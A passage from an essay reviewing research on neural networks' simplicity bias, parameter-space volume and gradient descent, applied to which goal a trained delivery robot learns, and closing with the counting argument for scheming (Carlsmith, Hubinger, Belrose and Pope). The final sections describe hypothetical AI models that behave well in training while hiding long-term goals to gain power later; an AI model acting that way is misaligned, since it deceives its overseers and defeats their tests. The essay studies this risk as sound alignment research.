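*Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that any method of prediction has a "simplicity bias" in some sense, because it corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so it is not useful to treat the Lempel-Ziv prior as a proxy for one universal preference for simplicity. This seems right as a warning about the word "simplicity", but it doesn't undermine the measurements, which show that random networks favour strings that a particular compressor shortens.

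Theorists are also trying to connect simplicity to training more directly. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that looking for the smallest weights that fit the data is already a very strong preference for short programs. But it is hard to compare the simplicity of goals in practice. A robot's policy takes camera images as input, and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) notes that even defining a meaningful notion of simplicity is hard for functions with that many inputs. It therefore remains unclear whether "red door" is simpler than "nearest door". The same difficulty affects arguments that appeal to simplicity to predict that training will produce scheming, meaning good behaviour in training as a way to gain power later.

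### Guess and check against gradient descent

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) examines how much it matters that developers run an optimiser instead of drawing parameters at random. It compares two probabilities for each function f, given a training set S.

P_B(f|S) is the probability of ending up with f by guess and check, which means drawing parameters at random until a draw gets every training example right. It equals P(f)/P(S) if f fits the training data and 0 if it does not, where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. (The B stands for Bayesian.)

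P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training on S produces f. Training starts from random parameters and stops after the first full pass through the data in which the network gets every training example right.

The delivery robot whose camera registers redness as 2 is simple enough for an exact comparison of random sampling and gradient descent. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits its training data. If we draw both weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and keep only the draws that fit almost perfectly, about 63% of the resulting robots prefer the distant red door to the nearby blue one. Gradient descent from random weights drawn from the same bell curve also produces a red-door robot about 63% of the time, because training shifts the weights only in the direction that affects the loss and leaves the rest of the random start unchanged. With a standard deviation of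 0.1, both figures rise above 99.9%. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always produces a robot that prefers the red door.

Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that guess and check and gradient descent agree in this way for linear regression in general. For deep networks, researchers had to measure the agreement. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already made a first attempt with their seven-input network. They trained it on 118 of the 128 possible inputs, which left 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions that fit. The two probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. But plain SGD often failed to fit the data, so they used two variants of it. The agreement also became much worse when they assumed a narrower distribution of weights for the random networks.

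### Ten thousand to a million training runs

The 2020 study used larger networks and four real datasets, each reduced to a yes-or-no task.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | is a handwritten digit odd or even? | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | which of two groups does an item of clothing belong to? | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb | is a film review positive or negative? | 45,000 | 50 |
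| Ionosphere | do radar readings show structure in the upper atmosphere? | 301 | 50 |

Two networks again counted as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on every test item. To estimate P_SGD, Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks (designed for images) and one type of network for text. They used plain SGD and four variants (Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta) that adjust the step size in different ways.

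P_B was harder to estimate. A random network has practically no chance of labelling 10,000 images correctly, so guess and check would never finish. Mingard and colleagues instead used the fact that, as the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, known as a Gaussian process. Once some of the outputs are known, there are formulas for the distribution of the rest. The researchers fixed the outputs on the training images, drew outputs for the test images, and counted positive ones as 1 and the others as 0. The formulas are exact for squared-error loss. For cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, the researchers needed a further approximation and got noisier estimates.

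The main experiment used a fully connected network on MNIST and took a million samples with a Gaussian process and a million with SGD. About 10³⁰ functions fit the training data, but the same few dozen made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For these functions, P_B and P_SGD typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Functions found in both samples accounted for 99.96% of P_B and 97.70% of P_SGD. The average error on the test images was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD.

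The few dozen are unusual among the functions that fit the training data. Over half of those functions get between 47 and 53 of 100 test images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. Good functions are so heavily outnumbered that they can dominate only if each is vastly more probable than a typical bad one. Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B for functions with 0 to 100 errors and found that it varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, falling roughly exponentially as errors increased.

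These tiny probabilities are only approximate. The estimates should have added up to 1 but added up to about 0.1, a fairly small error given the range they span. Nobody can measure P_SGD for the bad functions, because no feasible number of training runs would ever produce one. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that SGD follows the same exponential pattern even at the lowest probabilities.

Some researchers conclude that most of the inductive bias exists before training, because good functions take up so much of the parameter space that almost any reasonable search would find them.

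### Where the two methods came apart

The optimiser still mattered. On MNIST, Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. The size of the random batches also mattered. With Adam and the cross-entropy loss, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, then fell to 2.14% when the steps for the larger batches were made four times as big. With the squared-error loss, however, larger batches improved accuracy. An idealised version of gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps, missed functions that together made up about a third of SGD's probability.

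The largest gap appeared when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. The average error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of P_B, but only 24.3% of P_SGD. So training still reached nearly all the functions that guess and check favoured, but most training runs ended at other functions.

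Their explanation is that random labels reduce the differences in volume between functions. If one function takes up a trillion times as much of the parameter space as another, gradient descent will probably find the bigger one whatever the quirks of the optimiser, but if it takes up only three times as much, those quirks can determine which one it finds.

This is a serious limitation for predicting goals. Suppose that among the policies that fit the robot's training data, "nearest door" has three times the volume of "red door". Volume alone then predicts "nearest door" at 3 to 1. But if training favours "red door" by a factor of ten relative to its volume, the actual odds are more than 3 to 1 for "red door". Mingard and colleagues were right to be impressed by the agreement they found, because a factor of ten is a small error on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude. But nobody has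 shown that the volumes of rival goals differ by anything like that much, and there is no obvious reason to expect it here, since both of the robot's policies are simple and fit the data.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks generalise at all, when they could fit the data in so many bad ways, from the question of why one well-functioning network generalises slightly better than another. They claim to have answered only the first. Predicting which of two sensible policies a network will learn looks more like the second.

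They also compare their result to evolution. In computer models of evolving RNA, the shapes that a population reaches first are roughly those that random sequences produce most often, and natural RNA shows a similar pattern. They find the parallel intriguing and say it needs more work. Their conclusions do not depend on this analogy, because they measured the networks directly.

### Making the razor blunter

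Even if all of this is true and random networks favour simple functions, trained networks might generalise for some other reason. Testing this requires changing the preference for simplicity and seeing whether accuracy changes with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*.

They used networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth, S-shaped function. When the initial weights of such a network are large enough, it enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Random networks in this regime favour simple functions less strongly. Networks with the more common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have no such regime. The group built ten-layer tanh networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and set the standard deviation of the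 initial weights to either 1, which makes the networks behave much like ordinary ReLU networks, or 8, which puts them well into the chaotic regime. They trained each kind from 1,000 random starts on half of the 128 possible input combinations and tested it on the other half.

The ordinary networks did much better than the chaotic ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. The ordinary networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic ones most often learned a more complex one.

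The chaotic networks still favoured simple functions strongly. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the preference for simplicity is slightly weaker, so that the probability of each function falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions with complexity 120 then have about a thousand times as much total probability as those with complexity 20.

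The group used the random networks to forecast the complexity of the functions that trained networks would learn. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that a function at that level would fit the training data. They estimated that chance from the functions at that level with the fewest errors. The forecast matched the complexity of the functions that training found, for simple and complex targets, training sets of different sizes and both kinds of network. Because the forecast used no results from training, it is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. It also answers most of the objection that larger initial weights change gradient descent's starting point as well as the prior.

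Larger networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, behaved similarly. Accuracy fell as the initial weights grew, and for MNIST the group confirmed that random networks also became more complex. The group could not compute the full forecast for these larger networks, so the evidence is only that they followed a similar pattern.

The preference for simplicity depends on a network's design, and it can be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work on networks with special units that favour complex functions. It also describes work on transformers, the architecture behind language models, which prefer simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn from some noisy datasets.

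Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that such explanations presuppose that simpler models are better. The Oxford group can defend this assumption for accuracy, since standard image datasets do seem fairly simple, but the defense doesn't extend to goals. If the intended goal is more complicated than another goal that fits the training data, a preference for simplicity makes the network more likely to learn the other goal. For example, if a robot should deliver to the red door except during fire drills, but is trained in a building that never has them, it will probably ignore the exception.

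### From test images to a second building

All of these forecasts are about accuracy or complexity on inputs from the same source as the training data, but forecasting goals would require predictions about the second building.

The test items do not have to resemble the training data, because P_B(f|S) makes sense for any list of inputs. In principle, a researcher could train on the first building, put scenes from the second building on the test list, and measure what share of the networks that fit the training data go to the red door. This might take fewer samples than the original experiments. Mingard and colleagues found that doubling the number of test items roughly squared the number of samples they needed, because they had to count each string of answers separately. A goal covers many strings, which a researcher could count together. None of the Oxford experiments used test items unlike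 the training data, so they did not test whether P_B and P_SGD agree in unfamiliar situations.

It would not be safe to assume that the forecast holds. The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, and the 2020 study used fairly wide ones to stay close to that limit. Later tests, including those in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, have gone back to random sampling. In the limit that the Gaussian process describes, networks also do not learn new features, which are the internal quantities, such as redness or nearness, that a trained network computes from its input. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) wrote that their methods were unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalisation. But where the robot goes depends in large part on whether it learns to detect redness or nearness.

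The published version also suggests that much of the recent progress of systems like GPT-4 probably comes from inductive biases that the optimiser adds to the preference for simplicity that exists before training.

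## Whether gradient descent adds preferences of its own

If most of a network's inductive bias exists before training, replacing gradient descent with random sampling should change little. Several groups have tried this, with conflicting results. A model with two weights shows what we can learn from the comparison and one way it can mislead us.

### One example, two ways to fit it

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, and its only training example is that the input (1, 2) should give 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), but on the new input (2, −1) these three pairs give 10, 5 and 0 respectively.

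Gradient descent starts at (0, 0), where the slopes are −10 and −20. A step size of 0.05 takes the weights to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and the error halves each time until they settle at (1, 2). Every update is a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so the weights never move in the direction (2, −1), which is at right angles to it. The trained model therefore predicts 0 on the new input. This is the earlier result about linear regression, known as the minimum-norm rule. Of the weights that fit the training example, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squares, at 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

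Guess and check draws both weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and keeps the draws that fit the training example almost exactly. The accepted weights average (1, 2), but they still vary randomly along the direction (2, −1), which the training example does not constrain. The predictions on the new input average 0, with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24.

As with the delivery robot, the difference comes from the starting weights. If gradient descent also starts from weights drawn from that bell curve, its predictions have the same standard deviation of 2.24. A fair comparison therefore has to match the starting weights as well as the training data.

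In classification, gradient descent has a preference of its own. Once every example is on the right side of the boundary, larger weights still lower the usual loss by making the model more confident, so training keeps adjusting the boundary. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the one with the largest margin, the distance to the nearest example. If the nearest examples of two classes lie at 1 and 3 on a line, training moves the boundary towards 2, whereas guess and check accepts any boundary between 1 and 3.

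### An agreement that depended on the starting weights

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2022) propose the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that do not. On very simple image tasks, they used guess and check, which draws parameters at random and keeps the networks that fit the training data. They compared these networks with SGD networks that had a similar training loss, corrected for the size of the weights. Test accuracy was about the same, so they concluded that SGD's own bias was a secondary effect.

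Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the agreement to how Chiang's group had initialized SGD. That group drew each initial weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs very large. Once such a network labels every training image correctly, it is also extremely confident, so its loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny. Training then nearly stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the examples.

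Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, all of which correctly labelled the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Smaller weights would not have helped guess and check, because multiplying a whole layer of these networks by a positive number scales the outputs without changing the labels. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. Although these networks already labelled all 16 images correctly, nearly all of them improved with further training, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from an ordinary start. This is direct evidence that SGD is biased toward some fitting solutions over others, and that the ones it is biased toward occupy little of the volume.

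Widening the networks increased the gap between the two methods, because SGD became more accurate while guess and check hardly changed. The share of random networks that fit the data also hardly changed. Chiang's group had reported that width helped guess and check too, but that result depended on how one corrects for the size of the weights, and the trend reversed with Peleg and Hein's correction. Extra depth made guess and check worse and SGD either worse or no better, so Peleg and Hein attributed the effect of depth to the architecture.

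The tasks were tiny, with two classes and at most 32 training images (24 for colour photographs). Guess and check can't handle many more, because coin tosses would label all 32 images correctly only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With so few examples, many poor functions still fit. Mingard's group had found much closer agreement between gradient descent and random sampling with 10,000 images, though they estimated the random sampling results with a formula for infinitely wide networks.

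### What theorists can prove about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a model simple enough for proofs. The learner has to reconstruct a hidden matrix, which is a table of numbers, from a few weighted sums of its entries. The hidden matrix has low rank, which means that its rows are all combinations of a few rows. The learner's guess is the product of several weight matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them. The number of matrices is the depth, and the size of the inner ones is the width. The test uses weighted sums whose weights are at right angles to the training weights, just as (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2).

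Their first theorem shows that guess and check gets worse as the width grows. In the limit, a draw that fits the training data is no more likely to generalise well than a draw that ignores them. The proof works because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Knowing some weighted sums then reveals nothing about sums at right angles to them, exactly as in the example with two weights. The theorem assumes:

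- a function between the layers that is antisymmetric, such as tanh or none at all, which excludes ReLU;
- independent weights from a distribution symmetric around zero, with the usual scaling for width;
- a fixed tolerance for the training loss.

For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues. It applies to two linear layers and measurements that roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. Under those conditions, gradient descent from a small random start generalises well with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Together, the two theorems give what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proof that guess and check can be inferior to gradient descent.

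Some of gradient descent's advantage in the proof may come from the tiny starting weights, as it did with the two-weight model. In the theorem about gradient descent, doubling the width cuts the maximum allowed variance of the starting weights by a factor of more than 11,000. The theorem about guess and check keeps the underlying variance fixed.

Their other main theorem shows that guess and check becomes nearly perfect as depth increases, with the chance that a fitting draw generalises badly falling at least as fast as 1 divided by the depth. A long product of random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest (if each layer stretched it twice as much, ten layers would stretch it 1,024 times as much), so the product comes close to having rank one, like the hidden matrix the learner is looking for. The theorem requires a hidden matrix of exactly rank one, no nonlinear function,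 bell-curve weights rescaled to give the product a fixed size, and measurements that roughly preserve the size of matrices of up to rank two.

Depth changes which functions are common among random networks, and that helps only if the target is one of them. This may explain why depth helped here but hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Alexander and colleagues, however, suspect confounding factors in the image experiments. In their own tests, on 5×5 matrices with 15 training measurements, depth helped or hurt as the theory predicted.

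### Larger training sets

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the volume of parameter space that has each combination of training loss and test performance. They define entropy as the logarithm of this volume. They used a method physicists use to simulate molecules, which measures rare regions of a huge space better than guess and check. Their four tasks had training sets of 40 points, 730 houses, 250 handwritten digits and 2,500 colour photographs.

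Most networks with low training loss, measured by volume in parameter space, generally performed about as well as SGD-trained networks on test data, or better. If so, gradient descent adds nothing useful to test performance on these tasks, or even slightly harms it. According to the abstract of the published version (2026), the advantage of high-entropy networks is larger in narrower networks, which fits the theorem about width. An earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found that typical networks that fit the training data were much more accurate than trained ones, and that the gap grew with depth.

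A follow-up, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, examines grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. It compares gradient descent to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass. Gradient descent can trap the parameters in a region that fits the data but generalises badly, even though more of the parameter settings that fit the data lie elsewhere.

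### Counting networks with a random walk

Ari Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile these results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets and Yang's group larger ones, so they studied sizes in between.

Every weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, which turns volume into a count. Even the smallest network has 75,958 weights, so the number of possible settings has almost 23,000 digits. Pakman and colleagues divided these settings into cells, each with a certain training accuracy and a certain range of test accuracy, and estimated the size of each cell with the Wang-Landau algorithm:

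1. Start with the same estimated size for every cell.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and find the cell that the new setting belongs to.
3. If the new cell has a smaller estimate than the current one, move there. If its estimate is larger, move with a probability equal to the current estimate divided by the new one.
4. Multiply the estimate for the cell in which the walk now stands by a factor, initially about 2.72.
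5. When the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue, until the factor is almost 1.

Suppose there are two cells, one with 900 settings and the other with 100. At first the walk spends about 90% of its time in the larger cell, so that cell's estimate grows faster. The higher estimate makes the walk less likely to enter that cell. The walk visits both cells equally often once the larger cell's estimate is nine times the other's, which is the true ratio. This method finds the ratio without counting the settings one by one or relying on luck to find a fitting network.

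The calculation is still slow. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once in overlapping ranges of accuracy, and their longest run took 645 hours. They tested three architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The base network has one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units, the deeper one has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden units. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images, divided equally among ten classes.

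The table gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data, then the average for SGD, both in per cent. Guess and check would almost always find a network with test accuracy very close to the first figure in each pair.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 80.0 |
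| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

SGD won in all 18 comparisons, but its average lead fell from about 23 percentage points with 30 images to 10 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. Networks that fit the training data also became more alike as the training set grew, with their test accuracies clustering more tightly. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's preferences matter most when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly determines the outcome as data accumulate.

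That is a reasonable summary of the change from 30 images to 300, but the evidence is weaker after that. Between 300 and 600 images, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases. Leads measured in percentage points also have to shrink as both methods approach 100%. If we compare errors instead, random sampling made on average about 1.52 times as many errors as SGD with 30 images and still about 1.45 times as many with 600. For the wider network on MNIST, the ratio rose from 1.65 to 1.80.

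The size of the training set can't fully explain the conflict either. Yang's group used 250 MNIST images, and Pakman's group still found a clear lead for SGD with 300 and 600. The two groups also used different networks and different versions of gradient descent. Pakman's group trained networks whose weights were +1 or −1, which required an adapted method, and they warn that these networks differ from ordinary ones.

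### Volume as a consequence of simplicity

Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as an alternative to simplicity bias. They argue that well-generalising solutions take up a lot of volume because the architecture favours simple functions and the target happens to be simple.

They draw on earlier work that makes the connection precise. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target function. Guess and check then needs at most about 1/p draws on average, because it stops at the target if no other function has fitted the training examples first. It effectively chooses from a list of about 1/p functions, and standard learning theory implies that the number of examples needed to choose well from such a list grows with log(1/p). A target whose probability is one in a trillion therefore needs only about twice as many examples as one whose probability is one in a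 million.

By this argument, more data helps random sampling, but only if the new examples eliminate wrong functions. More runs in the delivery robot's first building cannot separate "red door" from "nearest door", so they could narrow the accuracy gap between SGD and guess and check without making the two methods agree more on which door the robot prefers.

### Good solutions in small regions

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) takes a different approach to the role of data. A minimum is a setting of the parameters from which small changes cannot reduce the loss. It is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. In a space with many dimensions, the width of a region has a large effect on its volume. A region twice as wide as another along each of 1,000 directions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

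Fan and colleagues trained image classifiers on datasets of different sizes. In one comparison, networks trained on 60 MNIST images reached about 67.5% test accuracy, and networks trained on all 60,000 reached about 97.7%. The more accurate networks also fit the 60 images, so training on the small set could in principle have found them, but it never did. To see why, they changed each network's parameters in 500 random directions until its loss on the small set passed a threshold, then used the distances to estimate the volume of the region below that threshold.

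The networks trained on 60 images had the larger regions. As the training set grew, nearly all regions shrank, but those of the less accurate networks shrank faster. On the full dataset, the accurate networks had the largest regions measured. So training tended to find large regions, as the volume hypothesis requires, but with little data the large regions did not contain the best solutions.

The pattern held for four image datasets. It broke down for larger training sets on two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97. On these tasks, networks sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could add up to a large total volume. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to refute, because nobody can measure all the regions.

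Still, the result suggests that training could almost never produce some goals that fit its data. A robot trained in a hundred varied buildings might learn to go to the red door everywhere. Its parameters would also fit the data from the first building alone, but if such parameters made up a very small part of all the settings that fit those data, a developer who trained the robot only in that building would almost never get them.

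*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, improves the method of measuring distances in random directions. In high dimensions, a few rare directions in which the network can move very far account for most of the volume, and random directions usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose use information the optimiser has already collected to sample the flatter directions more often. They also define the region as the nearby settings that give almost the same outputs as the trained network, whether or not those outputs are correct.

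For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that the chance of drawing a network from this region at random is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. They stress that they do not know how accurate such estimates are. An error of 0.1% in that exponent would change the probability by 360,000 orders of magnitude. The method may detect enormous differences in volume, but it can't establish that "nearest door" has three times the volume of "red door".

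Scherlis and Belrose predicted that networks that generalise badly would have smaller regions. They tested this with an image classifier trained to fit its normal training data but do badly on certain held-out images. Its region ended up smaller than an ordinary classifier's, as earlier work had found in smaller networks. For much of the training, however, its region was larger, and it shrank below the other at about the time the classifier began to overfit. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such measurements will eventually help detect scheming or other hidden behaviour, but their experiments measured only overfitting.

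They also doubt that gradient descent samples solutions strictly in proportion to volume. Suppose a valley is ten times as curved in one direction as in another. If gradient descent starts from many random points, their spread shrinks exponentially faster in the steep direction, and after a while it might be 90 times as wide in the gentle direction as in the steep one. Sampling in proportion to volume, with more weight on low losses, would give a ratio of about three. They therefore favour a weaker hypothesis, that volume predicts which valley training ends up in but not where in the valley.

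### The same training, a hundred times

Even if volume correctly predicts how often training reaches each solution, a single run reaches only one. Path dependence is the degree to which the final solution depends on the random seed, the order of the data and what the network learned first. The robot that started with a pure nearest-door policy and kept it throughout training is an extreme case of path dependence.

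The classic experiment is *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019), by McCoy, Min and Linzen. They further trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small output layer added on top. On held-back data from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

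They then tested the models on sentences in which swapping two nouns changes the meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. The models' accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The training data had supported a rule based on grammar and a rule based on overlapping words about equally, and small chance differences in training changed how much each model relied on them. This is much closer to the problem of the second building than the experiments on volume are, because the test sentences separate rules that the training data rarely separated.

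More recent results suggest that path dependence varies with the task and the measure used. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD reached about the same average accuracy whether it started from ordinary random weights or from a network that already fitted the data. But two sets of networks with the same average accuracy can make quite different mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that on the spiral and arithmetic tasks, changing the random seeds altered the volume of the final region about as much as changing the amount of data did.

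Differences between runs do not by themselves show that gradient descent has preferences of its own. If two rules had equal volume, random sampling would also find each of them about half the time. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggested that BERT runs differ because training has many solutions that are about equally attractive. To isolate the optimiser's contribution, researchers would need to compare SGD with random sampling on inputs where the rules disagree, which the Oxford experiments did not do.

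Such a comparison would still give only a probability for each goal, and a developer who trains one large model gets a single draw from that distribution. If the model resembles the BERT runs, the developer won't be able to tell from its accuracy on held-out data which goal it learned.

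## The counting argument for scheming

If test accuracy doesn't show what a model has learned, a developer can test the model in new situations, as with the delivery robot in the second building. This check fails if the model is scheming, which means behaving well now to gain power later. A careful schemer would pass the same tests as a trustworthy model, so researchers have tried to work out in advance how likely training is to produce a schemer.

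Much of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument, an inference from "more of the possible outcomes have property X" to "the outcome will probably have property X".

### Many goals that lead to the same behaviour

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) illustrates the argument with a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of time that the reward covers. The model could do well because it wants gold coins in the episode, or something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific. But a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time could do equally well, if it understands that it is in training and expects good behaviour to protect its goal from modification and bring it power later. So could a model that wants staples or happiness. Since almost any long-term goal will do,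 there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that perform well. Other things being equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he does not rely on it. It treats SGD as if it picked at random from a list of high-scoring models. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob much prefers Mexican food, the numbers say little about where he will eat. Training can also be very selective. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities. Then 100 steps would cancel the schemers' advantage, and a large training run has far more steps than that. (Carlsmith made up the ratio.)

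He is moved instead by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. His overall estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than a human, understands its own situation and went through standard training. That estimate also reflects considerations unrelated to counting.

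Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a stronger conclusion in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He imagines training so thorough that every remaining candidate model fully understands what the developers want and does it. To show how such models might still differ, he borrows an analogy about people who follow the Bible. One person may follow it because he has exactly God's values, another because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and a third, like Pascal with his wager, because he wants to avoid hell. There is essentially one way to have exactly God's values, but the third person can care about anything.

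Hubinger then turns the count into a comparison of lengths. Suppose a model consists of a picture of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. Every model that does well needs roughly the same picture and planner, so the difference in length comes from the objective. A model that shares the developers' aim has to encode that aim, however complicated it is, while a schemer can have the shortest possible long-term objective. The schemer's advantage therefore grows with the complexity of the developers' aim.

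Hubinger makes a separate argument for when path dependence is high. Early in training, a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as nearness for the delivery robot. Correcting these substitutes takes many small steps with diminishing returns. Turning them into long-term goals may take one simple change, after which the model has its own reason to do exactly what the developers want. This argument does not rely on counting, so the objections to counting do not apply to it. But he cites no experiment in which a network made such a change, and it is a guess that the change would be small for gradient descent.

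### The same count predicts memorisation

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the counting argument in 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their main objection is that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that ordinary training should produce a function that overfits. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because a function that generalises must give the right answers outside the training set, while one that overfits can give any answers there.

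Belrose and Pope take their numbers from an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all of them right. Only a tiny share of these functions also get more than half of the other problems right. Belrose and Pope found this share too small for standard software to compute, and a rough calculation with logarithms puts it at one in 10 to the power of 185 million. Yet the trained networks did generalise to new problems. By this count, wider networks should generalise worse, because they can compute even more functions that fail on new problems, but they usually generalise better.

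Belrose and Pope use a result from Tom Goldstein's group to show that networks can compute the bad functions. The group added a term to the loss that rewarded an image classifier for mistakes on a separate set of pictures. The resulting "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing scores 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%. SGD found these good networks even though the poisoned ones were usually close to them in parameter space.

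This refutes the strict counting argument, at least when it counts functions. Belrose and Pope think it also refutes the hazy version, because people once had the same vague feeling that there were lots of ways to overfit. Carlsmith replies by returning to the example of Bob. If Bob went golfing last week, although his town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we learn that he likes golf but little about his taste in restaurants. Similarly, SGD's avoidance of overfitting shows that it has some bias, but this bears on scheming only if the same bias also works against schemers. One possibility is a bias toward networks that behave the same way in training and afterwards. But a schemer pursues the same goal throughout, so this bias would not obviously work against it.

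I think Carlsmith is right that the overfitting result does not settle the matter, but it does make the hazy argument less credible. Anyone who reasoned that way about neural networks in 2006 would have been badly wrong about whether they overfit, the best-studied question in the field.

### Three answers about one chord

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on what we list as the outcomes. In Bertrand's paradox, a standard example, we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

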